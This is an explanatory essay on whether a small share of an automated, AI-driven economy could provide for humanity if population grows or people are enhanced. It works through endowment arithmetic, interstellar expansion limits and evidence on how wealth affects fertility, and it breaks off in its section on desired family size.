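# Whether human resource demands would stay small under population growth and enhancement

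## What is claimed when human needs are called small?

Several writers on the long-run economics of artificial intelligence (AI) argue that if machines come to do nearly all the work, the economy could grow so large that a very small share of its output would keep every living person in comfort. Providing generously for humanity would then leave almost all output for other purposes. The size of that share depends on how many people there are and how much each of them claims, and both could change. People might have more children once machines can look after them. They might also live for centuries, alter their bodies and minds in ways that make them want more, or move into computers and copy themselves.

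### An economy that runs without human labour

Economists who study this prospect start from full automation. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define transformative AI as algorithms that let machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without human help. In their model, output depends on physical capital and on cognitive work done by people or AI. As long as some essential tasks need a person, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of them, computers, robots and other machines become the bottleneck, and labour's share of income tends to zero while capital's tends to one.

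Whether full automation will happen is in dispute. *Redistributive Policies* also models futures in which AI remains a tool, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records opinions ranging from net job creation to nearly full unemployment. The small-share argument is about what would follow if full automation did happen.

People in such an economy would live mainly on returns from property or on transfers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written on this subject, illustrated the possible scale in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Humanity now uses about 10^13 watts, and sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would give each person around a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains,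 a million watts could power 50,000 brain-equivalents of machine labour per person. At $100 an hour around the clock, that labour would cost about $44 billion a year at today's wages (Shulman rounds it up to more than $50 billion).

Governments already redistribute a noticeable part of output, in some places half of it. Shulman argues that if output rose a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments simply kept doing this, people would on average be hundreds of times richer than today. Wages might matter little even if they rose. For example, he imagines someone who could earn $500,000 a year by working but could draw $100 million from a share in land and natural resources. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that redistributing 1% of world output fairly evenly might let everyone live in luxury.

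People might not actually receive the 1%. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity in this scenario to a landed aristocracy that lives on rents from a highly productive AI population, and doubts that it would keep that position in a competitive economy, even if humans owned all the capital at first. Shulman himself worries about dictatorships that no longer need their citizens as soldiers or taxpayers. Both concerns are about whether people would keep a share. The separate issue here is whether a small share would be enough if they did.

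### Two statements of the argument

The best-known version comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A digital mind is any mind that runs on computer hardware, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shulman argue that some digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. On a simple utilitarian view, which counts only the total of well-being, such minds should get everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore compare three policies:

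- (A) all resources go to humans;
- (B) all resources go to super-beneficiaries;
- (C) 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

For a utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because the total would be many orders of magnitude larger than present wealth. It therefore seems attractive to give up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C. Bostrom and Shulman repeat the comparison in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) and add some possible minimum shares for humanity. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. Another, which they think has a weaker case, is around 10% of all natural resources and wealth for the humans alive at the transition.

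The second version uses money. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) imagines an economy in which 5% of world output would pay everyone $40,000 a year and also provide futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, the cash alone comes to $304 trillion a year, which is 5% of about $6.1 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for what money buys in different countries. The economy would have to grow by a factor of 48 to 75, or roughly six doublings. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace the growth would take some two centuries. The paper cites the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives.

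The two versions require quite different amounts of growth. Policy C's 0.01% could pay the same $40,000 to the same 7.6 billion people only if the economy were about 37,500 times its 2017 size, or about fifteen doublings.

### Why a small share could be enough

Both versions rely on diminishing returns. The first $40,000 buys food, shelter and medicine, which matter more than what a tenth $40,000 buys. Bostrom and colleagues say that with great wealth, a small fraction of output could almost fully satisfy many values of this kind. They add that the diminishing returns need hold only "over reasonable expenditure brackets". Where they hold, the size of the share matters less than whether it is above zero. A poor state that gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid changes little, but an extremely rich one could give the whole world an excellent life with the same percentage. Bostrom and colleagues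 call such generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

The figure of 90%, which Shulman and Bostrom offer as a judgement and do not derive, depends on how fast the returns diminish. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose that this holds, that human numbers stay constant, and that energy stands in for resources. By Shulman's figures, the solar system offers about 4 × 10^13 times the energy that humanity now uses. The ten-thousandth that policy C leaves to humans is still four billion times present use, but it would deliver only about 71% of the improvement over today that policy A would. With the 10^18 to 10^20 stars that Bostrom and colleagues think might be reachable, the figure rises to 87% or 88%. To get above 90% on this scale, human wants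 have to level off faster than a logarithm does, as they very probably do for food, medicine and housing.

Some wants may not level off. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that "only a very little" would secure a very high standard of living for all of existing humanity, and that a person has little selfish use for a trillion times as much physical stuff. But he also named purposes that could still absorb distant resources, including aesthetics, environmentalism and the wish to have many descendants. That last wish complicates the claim that human needs are small because, unlike someone who wants a large house, someone who wants as many descendants as possible can always use more resources, and each descendant is a new person with a claim of their own.

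### Number of people times claim per person

The calculation behind the $40,000 holds the population at 7.6 billion. Shulman's "very little" is for *existing* humanity. Both statements of the argument thus assume a roughly constant number of people who are much like us in what they need and want. Written out, the assumption concerns a product:

total demand = number of people × claim per person, or D = N × c.

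The share of output that people need is then D divided by Y, where Y is the output of the whole economy. In the example above, 7.6 billion people at $40,000 each need 5%. Ten times as many people would need half of the same output. If each of those 76 billion also claimed ten times as much, the total would be five times the economy's output. Growth in Y can offset this, and might do so easily for a time. The argument fails only if D grows faster than Y for long enough.

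More births raise N, and so do longer lives, because fewer people die while others go on being born. Copying emulations would raise it fastest. An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Someone who became one by uploading could in principle be duplicated like any other file. Enhancement mainly raises c, if people with greater capacities find more things worth having. Subjective speed, the amount of time an emulation experiences per unit of clock time, also affects c. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year, and that running faster requires more hardware.

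Uploading, by contrast, could cut the claim per person by a large factor while removing the biological limits on the number of persons. A mind in a computer needs no farmland or heating, and the same paper supposes, as an illustration, that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year.

These possibilities are hard to dismiss as irrelevant to the argument, because its proponents count most of them among the benefits. When Bostrom and Shulman describe how far the human standard of living could rise, they list extreme longevity, cognitive enhancement, physical riches and, for those who upload, thinking orders of magnitude faster.

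### A stock, an income or a fraction

The human endowment, meaning the resources set aside for human beings, can take three forms, and they respond differently to a growing population.

| Form of endowment | Each person's part | If the population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock S | S/N, once | Each part halves |
| Fixed yearly income I | I/N every year | Each part halves |
| Constant fraction f of output Y | fY/N every year | Each part holds if output has doubled too |

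A stock also runs down as people consume it, unless they invest it and live on the return, which makes it an income. Existing proposals for sharing the gains from AI differ along these lines. Growiec and colleagues warn that a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) would soon become irrelevant in a growing economy if its nominal amount stayed fixed, and they discuss tying it to output or to capital. Under universal basic capital, people hold rights to a share of capital income, so their payments rise automatically with the capital stock. Their paper is about inequality and does not cover growth in the number of recipients, but the effect of that growth is also determined by whether people receive a fixed amount or a share.

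A constant fraction of output is by far the safest while the economy grows quickly. Bostrom and colleagues rely on this when they suggest that some additional children could be allowed without any special provision, as long as the population grows no faster than the economy. If growth stops at some physical limit, the same fraction becomes a fixed income and no longer gives this protection.

Policy C is less protective than its percentages make it look, for a similar reason. It gives humans a fraction of *resources*, and if resources are ultimately matter and energy, that fraction is a stock. The suggested quadrillionth per person is also a stock. For eight billion people it adds up to 0.0008% of the total, well within the 0.01% that policy C allows. At 100 billion people it would use up the whole 0.01%.

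### The Malthusian condition

The worst case for any of these endowments is a Malthusian condition, in which population has grown until average income is near the minimum needed to survive and reproduce. The term comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, the English economist who wrote on population from 1798. Population rises as long as income stays above that minimum. If output cannot keep pace, each new person lowers the average, and growth stops only when people can no longer afford to add to their number. A larger endowment delays this result and supports more people once it arrives, but leaves each of them no better off.

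*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay on farming societies, observes that world population has risen more or less continuously since farming began. Farmers were still filling up the land when industry changed the basis of production, and the essay concludes that the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost does not matter. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects ordinary births to bring about the Malthusian condition within a few generations. The objection is weaker for minds that can multiply in minutes, or over the very long periods needed to reach other galaxies.

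The people who make the small-share argument recognize that population growth is a problem for it. Shulman and Bostrom write that Malthusian growth among digital minds would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable", and that an equal basic income open to such minds could quickly exhaust public funds. They give a human example too. If people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict the practice, since otherwise a few enthusiasts would bankrupt the welfare system. Bostrom and colleagues see a choice between controlling the creation of new beings and risking vast numbers living at the minimum, and they prefer the controls.

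They say much less about humans who reproduce in the ordinary way. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* grants in one sentence that Malthusian concerns will arise for them too "over longer timescales", as evolution favours those who use modern prosperity to raise larger families. Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia* raises the concern that population growth could reduce wealth per head, but the review *deep utopia* (2024) argues that the book offers too little analysis to tell whether there is a good answer. The reviewer does not think Malthus is a strong argument against utopia, only that readers cannot judge how uncomfortable the trade-offs would be.

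One remedy Shulman described to 80,000 Hours is to give the existing human population an endowment that no government could later tax away. This would keep an expanding population of AIs from diluting the human share, but the owners' children or copies could still divide it among ever more people.

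## How long would a fixed endowment last a growing population?

A fixed endowment lasts until total demand catches up with it. Suppose that the endowment is a steady income of energy, E, that N people live today, that each claims c, and that their number grows at a constant rate r. After t years total demand is N × c × e^(rt), which equals the endowment when

t = ln(E / (N × c)) / r.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the number of times the endowment could meet today's demand. Nachtrieb and Smith use this equation in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) to estimate when the world's energy use would reach physical limits. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner had earlier applied it to the human population in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975).

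### A ten-thousandth of the Sun

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If people received 0.01% of that, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C, they would have 3.8 × 10^22 watts. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the world now uses 633 exajoules a year, or about 2.4 kilowatts for each of today's 8.3 billion people. If each person used roughly four times that, 10 kilowatts for everything from food to transport, the endowment would support about 4 × 10^18 people. That is about 460 million times the present population, but the population would reach it after only 29 doublings.

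| Growth in numbers | Doubling time | Endowment lasts, at 10 kW a person | Endowment lasts, at 100 kW a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | None | No end | No end |
| 0.1% a year | 690 years | 20,000 years | 17,700 years |
| 1% a year | 69 years | 2,000 years | 1,770 years |
| 3.5% a year | 20 years | 570 years | 500 years |
| Doubling every month | 1 month | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |

No biological population could double every month, though copied minds might. Demand per person makes little difference to how long the endowment lasts. Multiplying it by ten shortens the time by 3.3 doublings, whatever the size of the endowment, which is 230 years at 1% growth. At that rate, the endowment would last about 1,500 years even if each person used the million watts that Shulman imagined. A larger endowment also makes little difference. If people received the whole Sun instead of a ten-thousandth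 of it, they would gain about 920 years at 1% growth. The growth rate matters more, because halving it doubles the time.

If the population holds steady or falls, demand never rises to meet the income, but a stock still runs down. Nachtrieb and Smith's example is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that fusion reactors could burn. At today's rate of energy use, the oceans' deuterium would last 25 billion years. With 1% annual growth, it would last about 1,900. If energy use instead fell by 1% a year, all future consumption would add up to a hundred years' worth at the present rate, a tiny fraction of the supply.

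Most of the 2,000 years of growth in the table could not happen on Earth. If 4 × 10^18 people were spread over Earth's entire surface, including the oceans, there would be about 7,500 per square metre. Von Hoerner calculated two much earlier limits. Wheat grown on every hectare of land would feed about 180 billion people. Waste heat would warm the planet by about 1 °C once energy use reached 2.1 × 10^15 watts, which is 210 billion people using 10 kilowatts each. At 1% growth, the population would reach these limits in a little over three centuries. Any additional people would then have to live in space or in computers.

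### Expansion to other stars

Other stars offer far more energy than the Sun, and settlers could keep spreading outward, but their territory cannot keep growing exponentially. If a sphere of settlement expands at a constant speed v, its radius after t years is vt and its volume is (4/3)πv³t³. The volume grows by 4πv³t² a year, so its *relative* growth rate is 3/t. Faster ships reach a larger volume, but its growth rate is still 3% a year after 100 years and 1% after 300. Any population that keeps growing at a fixed percentage rate must eventually outpace this expansion.

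Von Hoerner calculated how large the settled sphere would be when its edge had to move at the speed of light to keep up with the population. At 2% growth, its radius would be 150 light-years (about 50 parsecs), which he called an amazingly small limit. He concluded that interstellar expansion, even with perfect technology, would delay the population problem by only 500 years.

The 500-year figure appears to be based on an error. Von Hoerner counted 500,000 stars inside the sphere, but 500,000 is the sphere's volume in cubic parsecs. At the density he gives, 0.06 stars per cubic parsec, the sphere holds about 31,000 stars. If 6% of them have a habitable planet, as he assumes, the extra room would last about 380 years, which doesn't change his conclusion.

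Later calculations disagree more about the date than the distance. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) reports that McInnes, who called this boundary the "light cage" in 2002, placed it at 300 light-years for 1% growth and thought people would reach it after 8,000 years. That time estimate is generous because he starts from a sphere the size of Earth and assumes people would fill interstellar space just as densely. With growth of 0.87% to 1.23% a year, *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) puts the boundary at 70 to 100 parsecs (about 230 to 330 light-years) and the date between 2900 and 3400.

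Expansion also helps little in the worked example. Suppose that ships leave today at the speed of light, every star is as bright as the Sun, and people receive 0.01% of each star's output as soon as a ship arrives. With von Hoerner's density of stars, the endowment would last about 4,000 years instead of 2,000 at 1% growth, and about 1,000 years instead of 570 at 3.5%. If the population doubled every month, the endowment would run out before any ship reached the nearest star, more than four light-years away.

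It is less clear what happens at the limit. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes saw only two outcomes, a collapse that ends the civilization or a coordinated, voluntary check on growth. The 2018 paper uses "doomsday" for something milder, a fairly sudden but survivable change in how people live and grow. At ordinary human growth rates the milder outcome seems more likely, because people would see the limit coming for centuries, though they would still have to agree on what to do about it.

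### A quadrillionth for everyone

Bostrom and Shulman's proposed minimum of a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources per person allows only 10^15 shares. Today's population would have to double 17 times to use them all, which would take about 1,170 years at 1% annual growth, 330 years at 3.5%, and 17 months if the population doubled monthly. Policy C's 0.01% would provide this minimum for only the first 100 billion people, a population that would be reached in about 250 years at 1% growth.

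Running out of shares would not mean poverty, because if the accessible universe contains 10^18 to 10^20 stars, a quadrillionth of it is between a thousand and a hundred thousand stars. But few of these would be usable in time. After 1,170 years, even ships travelling at the speed of light would have reached only about 12 million stars. Each of the 10^15 people alive by then would own a thousand stars or more, but there would be nearly 90 million people for every star reached. Almost all of the guaranteed minimum would consist of claims on other galaxies, which no one could use for millions of years at the earliest.

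The proposal covers "everybody" but doesn't specify whether that includes people not yet born. If it covers only those alive at the transition to advanced AI, population growth cannot exhaust the shares, but heirs must divide them. Bostrom and Shulman write that with digital minds, a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". In the worked example, the short run is 2.4 years and the very long run is 2,000 years.

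### A constant fraction of a growing economy

If a population receives a constant fraction of output, its income per person grows at the growth rate of output minus that of population. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), writes that Malthus's predictions failed because the economy grew faster, and the population more slowly, than Malthus expected. Bostrom gives recent growth rates of about 3% a year for the world economy and just over 1% for population. With a gap of two percentage points, income per person doubles every 35 years.

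Suppose that output rises in step with energy use, that both grow at 3% a year while population grows at 1%, and that people together receive 0.01% of the total. At today's scale they would get a quarter of a watt each, which is useless. After about 530 years they would have 10 kilowatts each. After 1,020 years the economy would be using the Sun's entire output, and each person would have about 170 million watts. Output would then stay constant while population kept growing, so income per head would fall by 1% a year. It would return to 10 kilowatts about 2,000 years from now, the same date as for the fixed endowment. Economic growth would make people far richer in the meantime but would not change that date, which depends only on the ceiling on output and the rate of population growth.

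With faster economic growth, people would sooner become comfortable and reach the limits of their resources. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI's electricity demand has recently grown by 15% a year. If the world's energy use grew at that rate, it would equal the Sun's output in about 200 years. With the yearly doublings that Hanson considers possible, it would take 44 years.

Energy is an imperfect measure of income, since people may find better uses for each watt. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (2014), also points out that a growing part of what people consume is information. A hammer serves one user, but a song, a design or a medical discovery can serve everyone who wants it, and its value rises with the number of people who can use it. Ord adds that a larger population includes more inventors and artists. That benefit would shrink if machines did most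 of the inventing, but information would remain easy to share. Food, living space and computing power would still have to be divided among more people.

### Competition from those who multiply

So far we have assumed that everyone grows at the same rate. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), argues that a few fast-growing lineages would be enough to create scarcity even in the kind of future Bostrom describes in *Deep Utopia*, where technology can give people almost anything they want. Evolution needs only differences in rates of reproduction and inherited traits that affect them. An AI system that could replicate itself and keep its descendants' design stable would start such a lineage, and if its descendants reproduced faster than they died, their number would grow exponentially. Beings with no interest in reproducing would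 then have to compete for resources with an ever-growing population. Even a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light would be finite, and Schwitzgebel expects the crowding to be worst for those who stay near its origin.

The arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose that 99.9% of humanity stays constant in number while the other 0.1%, about 8 million people, grows at 3.5% a year. The average growth rate is only 0.0035% at first, but the growing group outnumbers everyone else after about 200 years. It fills the worked example's endowment after about 770 years, compared with 570 if everyone had grown at 3.5% from the beginning.

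Much depends on whether a group can keep up such a rate for centuries, and on how people hold their resources. Population growth shrinks equal payments from a common pool, but it takes nothing from someone with secure title to a particular supply of energy, as long as the title holds against neighbours who may become far more numerous. Schwitzgebel thinks that reproductive competition might well be cooperative, since evolution often rewards loyalty and mutual benefit. But he also thinks that a future without such competition would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage could start it again. *The Future of Humanity* describes a "singleton", a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level, which might prevent this because it could control even the direction of evolution. Preventing every such lineage from starting would require a great deal of power, and keeping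 that power in check would be a serious problem.

### Soft limits, hard limits and the growth rate

Numbers like 4 × 10^18 are less definite than they look. Ord distinguishes a soft limit, beyond which people cannot go on as before without disaster, from a hard limit, which they could not safely exceed even with every available technology and policy. His main example is food. The world already uses most of its arable land, so in one sense it is close to the limit, but meat production uses land very inefficiently, and people who ate less meat could feed many more. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s might have come true if irrigation, fertilizers, pesticides and new cereals had not raised the limit.

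In the worked example, 10 kilowatts a person is a soft limit. If each person used only the energy in 2,500 calories of food a day, about 120 watts, the endowment would last roughly 440 years longer at 1% growth. The 0.01% is also soft, since it is a political choice that a later generation could change. The total output of the Sun and the speed of light are hard limits, at least under present physics.

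Ord warns that people may fail to adjust even when they could. Rich countries might keep eating meat as food became scarce and price the poor out of the market, and he asks whether that should count as overpopulation or selfishness. Similarly, if some people claimed a million watts each from a human endowment, others could run short long before the population reached any physical limit.

None of these calculations can show which growth rate will hold, and von Hoerner's own paper shows how past growth can mislead. World population was growing by 2.0% a year in 1972, and the rate had been rising for centuries. He therefore took seriously a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, whose fitted curve reached an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. He predicted some drastic change within a few decades, brought about by either great effort or deep suffering, rather than an infinite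 population. If growth had stayed at 2%, there would now be about 11 billion people. Instead there are 8.3 billion, and growth has fallen below 1% a year, mainly because people chose to have fewer children.

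## Do richer people with free time have more children?

As long as people reproduce biologically and live about as long as they do now, birth rates determine how fast they would use up a fixed endowment. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current age-specific birth rates. Replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.1 where mortality is low. If mothers are on average 30 when their children are born, a total fertility rate of F leads in the long run to a yearly growth rate of roughly

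r = ln(F / 2.1) / 30.

The worked example's 1% growth therefore requires about 2.8 children per woman, and 3.5% growth requires six. At 1.5 children, typical of Europe, the population shrinks by 1.1% a year and halves every 62 years. Nine billion people would become about 300 million in three centuries, and the endowment would never run out.

### Fertility today and the coming peak

In the 1960s women had about five children each. According to IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the world average was 3.3 in 1990 and is now 2.3, and more than half of all countries are below 2.1. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slightly by 2100. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, expected a new edition of these projections in July 2026 (*Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy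 demand as global population could peak*, 2026), but the United Nations still lists the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the population to peak much earlier, at about nine billion around 2056, as Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports. They think the UN's 2026 world fertility figure of 2.23 children per woman misses recent declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines, and they put the rate at no more than 2.19. Because mortality and sex ratios differ between countries, they estimate world replacement fertility at 2.20, so humanity may already be just below it, though they admit that the gap between the two rates is within measurement error. The population keeps growing for a few decades anyway because the large generations born earlier are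 now having children.

Recent evidence supports the lower projection. Between its 2015 and 2024 editions, the UN cut its forecast of world population in 2100 from 11.21 to 10.18 billion. China had 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie, compared with the 6.2 the UN had expected, and its population is already 9.6 million below the 2024 forecast. Still, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are extending a trend, as von Hoerner did in the 1970s when the trend was in the opposite direction. For a fixed endowment, the 1.3 billion difference between the two peaks matters far less than how fertility changes afterwards.

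Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. According to Qazinform, Mexico's fertility rate in 2025 was 1.51 and Iran's was 1.35, while Colombia's was down to 1.01 and Thailand's to 0.87. PLN Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, which covers the same research, notes that Mexico's rate is lower than the 1.57 of white non-Hispanic women in the United States, although Mexico's output per head is only about 28% of the American level. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that very rich countries may end up with the highest fertility in the world, though still below replacement, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). That would reverse the old association between wealth and small families without producing population growth.

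### Why births fell, and which causes depend on work

The demographic transition is the historical fall in death and birth rates as societies grew richer. Death rates usually fell first, and populations grew quickly until birth rates fell too. Researchers have proposed several causes for the fall in birth rates, and only some of these would disappear if paid work did.

Lower child mortality is the oldest explanation. In most farming societies roughly half of all children died before adulthood, so a couple who wanted two grown children needed about four births. Better medicine and sanitation made the extra births unnecessary, and the end of work would not reverse this. But lower mortality doesn't explain why so many people now raise only one child or none.

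People in an automated economy would also still have contraception. It made small families easier to achieve, but it probably did not create the wish for them. French fertility began to fall in the late eighteenth century, and English fertility was below replacement in the 1930s, decades before the pill. Contraception would not stop people from having five children if they wanted to.

The value of parents' time is the cause most closely tied to employment. The economist Gary Becker treated children as something parents choose to have, subject to a budget of money and time. A higher wage makes a family richer, which should lead to more children, but parents also lose more income for each hour they spend away from work. Tsai, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility*, give this as one reason why comparisons of high and low earners can't isolate the effect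 of money. Without paid work, parents would have no wage to lose and no career to interrupt, but time with their children would still compete with travel, games, friends and other activities, which might be very enjoyable in a rich society.

Becker also argued that parents trade the number of children against how much they spend on each. Long schooling makes sense when it leads to a better job. If no jobs were left, this reason for having one expensively educated child instead of three would weaken, especially if machines could teach every child well at little cost. But parents might compete over something else, such as places at prestigious schools, which could stay scarce and sought after even if a degree no longer raised anyone's income.

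Later partnering reduces births because people who spend their twenties in education and insecure jobs have fewer fertile years left with a partner. Abundance would remove much of the financial reason for waiting, but people would still have to find partners, and many currently meet theirs through study or work.

Changed norms are the hardest cause to measure and the most likely to last. Childlessness carries less stigma than it once did, and people no longer depend on their children for support in old age. A guaranteed income would remove any remaining need for that support, so in this respect abundance would lower births further. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick examined housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and concluded that none of these could explain the worldwide decline alone. Their own explanation, which they call speculative, is that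 modern societies have made large families harder to raise and childlessness easier. On this explanation, large families are harder to raise partly because of long education, demanding careers and high expectations for each child. The end of work would ease at least the career demands.

### What happens when people receive money they did not earn

Lotteries come closest to an experiment on income alone, because a prize makes someone richer without raising their wage. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, followed 76,859 Swedes aged 18 to 44 when they took part in one of three lotteries. One was attached to savings accounts, another sold tickets by monthly subscription, and in the third, scratch-card winners drew their prizes on live television. The researchers compared people only within groups where chance had determined the size of the prize, such as people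 with the same number of tickets in the same draw. They then used population registers to count the children each person had over the next ten years.

Over ten years, men had 0.056 more children for each million kronor they won, a rise of 14%. A million kronor is about $140,000, or five and a half years of a typical Swede's disposable income. For women the estimate was also positive, but smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For both sexes together it was 0.033, or one extra child for every 30 people who won a million. The difference between men and women could be due to chance. It was clearest among winners over 35, which suggests that some of the women had won too late to have another child.

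Marriage explains part of the effect on men. A million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, or 30%, and Cesarini and colleagues attribute 20% to 40% of the additional births to changes in marriage and divorce. If winners marry because they have become richer than other men, making every man richer would not raise marriage rates. For this reason, Cesarini and colleagues regard their estimates as a likely upper bound for the effect of a general rise in wealth.

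Results from other countries range from almost no effect to a moderate increase. In Taiwan, Tsai and colleagues compared 1,218 households that won more than a million Taiwan dollars (about $33,000) with about 583,000 that won only small prizes. Over six years, the big winners had 0.066 more children per household than the others, a 21% increase over the others' average of 0.32. Most of the increase came from people who had been childless, and winning hardly affected those who already had children. The effect was stronger among people with low incomes or no liquid savings. Prizes above about $330,000, roughly the cost of raising a child to 17, accounted for most of the increase.

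Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2022), in *The Effect of Financial Resources on Homeownership, Marriage, and Fertility*, used tax records to study American state lottery winners. Winners were somewhat more likely to have a child soon after the win, but after five years they had no more children than they would have had anyway. Cesarini and colleagues put the three studies on the same scale and found that, within five years, a $100,000 windfall produced 2.1 extra children per hundred winners in Sweden, 1.4 in Taiwan and 0.07 in the United States. The weighted average is just under one, so each additional birth would take more than $10 million in prizes.

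A much older lottery had a larger effect. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lot, and each winner received a plot worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay, similar in relative terms to a million kronor today. Over the following 18 years, winners had 0.18 more children than non-winners, according to Cesarini and colleagues. Georgia was then a farming society where families were already large and children could work the land, so the comparison mostly shows how much the response depends on what children cost and contribute.

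Other windfalls reached whole communities. *Do Family Wealth Shocks Affect Fertility Choices?* (Lovenheim and Mumford, 2013) found that when an American homeowner's house gained $100,000 in value, the chance of having a child rose by 16% to 18%, while renters in the same housing markets showed no such increase. *Are Children "Normal"?* (Black and colleagues, 2013) found that births rose in Appalachia during the 1970s coal boom, when higher energy prices raised men's incomes. Mining employed mostly men, so the boom made families richer without much increasing the pay women gave up to care for children. Both results fit Becker's prediction that people want more children when they have more money and nothing else changes. They isolate the effect of money less well than a lottery does, since rising house prices and a coal boom also affect local jobs and public services.

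### Dividends and birth bonuses

Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. The payment resembles what an automated economy might provide, though it is far too small to live on. Jilani's *Can a universal basic income solve America's baby bust?* describes a study in the journal *Social Forces* which found that the payments raise the birth rate once they reach a certain level. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* compared Alaska with a weighted combination of similar states and found that part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points but employment did not change, so the dividend is evidence about how a little extra money affects people with jobs.

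Alaska's dividend also differs from a lottery prize in that children receive it too, so a family's income rises with each birth. A per-head dividend, an equal payment from a common pool to every living person including each newcomer, is therefore always partly a subsidy for having children.

Governments have tried such subsidies. Quebec paid up to C$8,000 for a birth between 1988 and 1997, with the largest sums for third and later children. Milligan (2005), in *Subsidizing the Stork*, estimated that fertility rose by about 12% on average and by 25% among families who qualified for the full amount. Spain introduced a payment of €2,500 per birth in 2007 and cancelled it in 2010. González and Trommlerová (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Fertility*, found that births rose by 3% after the introduction and fell by 6% after the cancellation, with a brief surge just before the deadline, evidently because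 some parents moved a planned birth forward. Even so, a few thousand euros tied to a birth changed behaviour about as much as far larger unconditional sums, so the form of a payment may matter more than its size.

### Citizens of the Gulf states

The oil-rich monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closest to having whole populations supported by something other than their own labour. Their governments use oil and gas revenue to give citizens public jobs, housing support, free healthcare and in some cases marriage grants. Yet fertility has fallen steeply. By UN estimates, Saudi women had about seven children each around 1980 and now have between two and three. In the United Arab Emirates, the figure is about 1.2 for all residents.

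These figures are hard to interpret. Roughly nine in ten residents of the Emirates are foreigners, many of them workers who live there without families, and citizens have considerably more children than the national average suggests. Citizens also work, often in undemanding government posts, so the region doesn't show what happens when jobs disappear. Over the same decades, child mortality fell sharply and women's education expanded, both of which normally reduce births. Religion, earlier marriage and cheap foreign nannies tend to increase them.

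Oil income did not prevent the demographic transition in the Gulf, though it may have slowed it. Fertility has fallen further in Iran, to 1.35 children per woman, and Iran has far less oil money per citizen than Saudi Arabia. But the two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence. The Gulf's experience does show that large transfers and household help won't necessarily keep families at their traditional size.

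### Do people want more children than they have?

Abundance would raise fertility in rich societies if work and cost now prevent people from having the families they want, but would leave it low if low fertility reflects what they want. Surveys of desired family size offer some support for the view that work and cost are holding fertility down. In 2023 Gallup found that Americans on average considered 2.7 children ideal, while the country's total fertility rate was about 1.6. European surveys typically find ideals slightly above two in countries where women have about 1.5 children.

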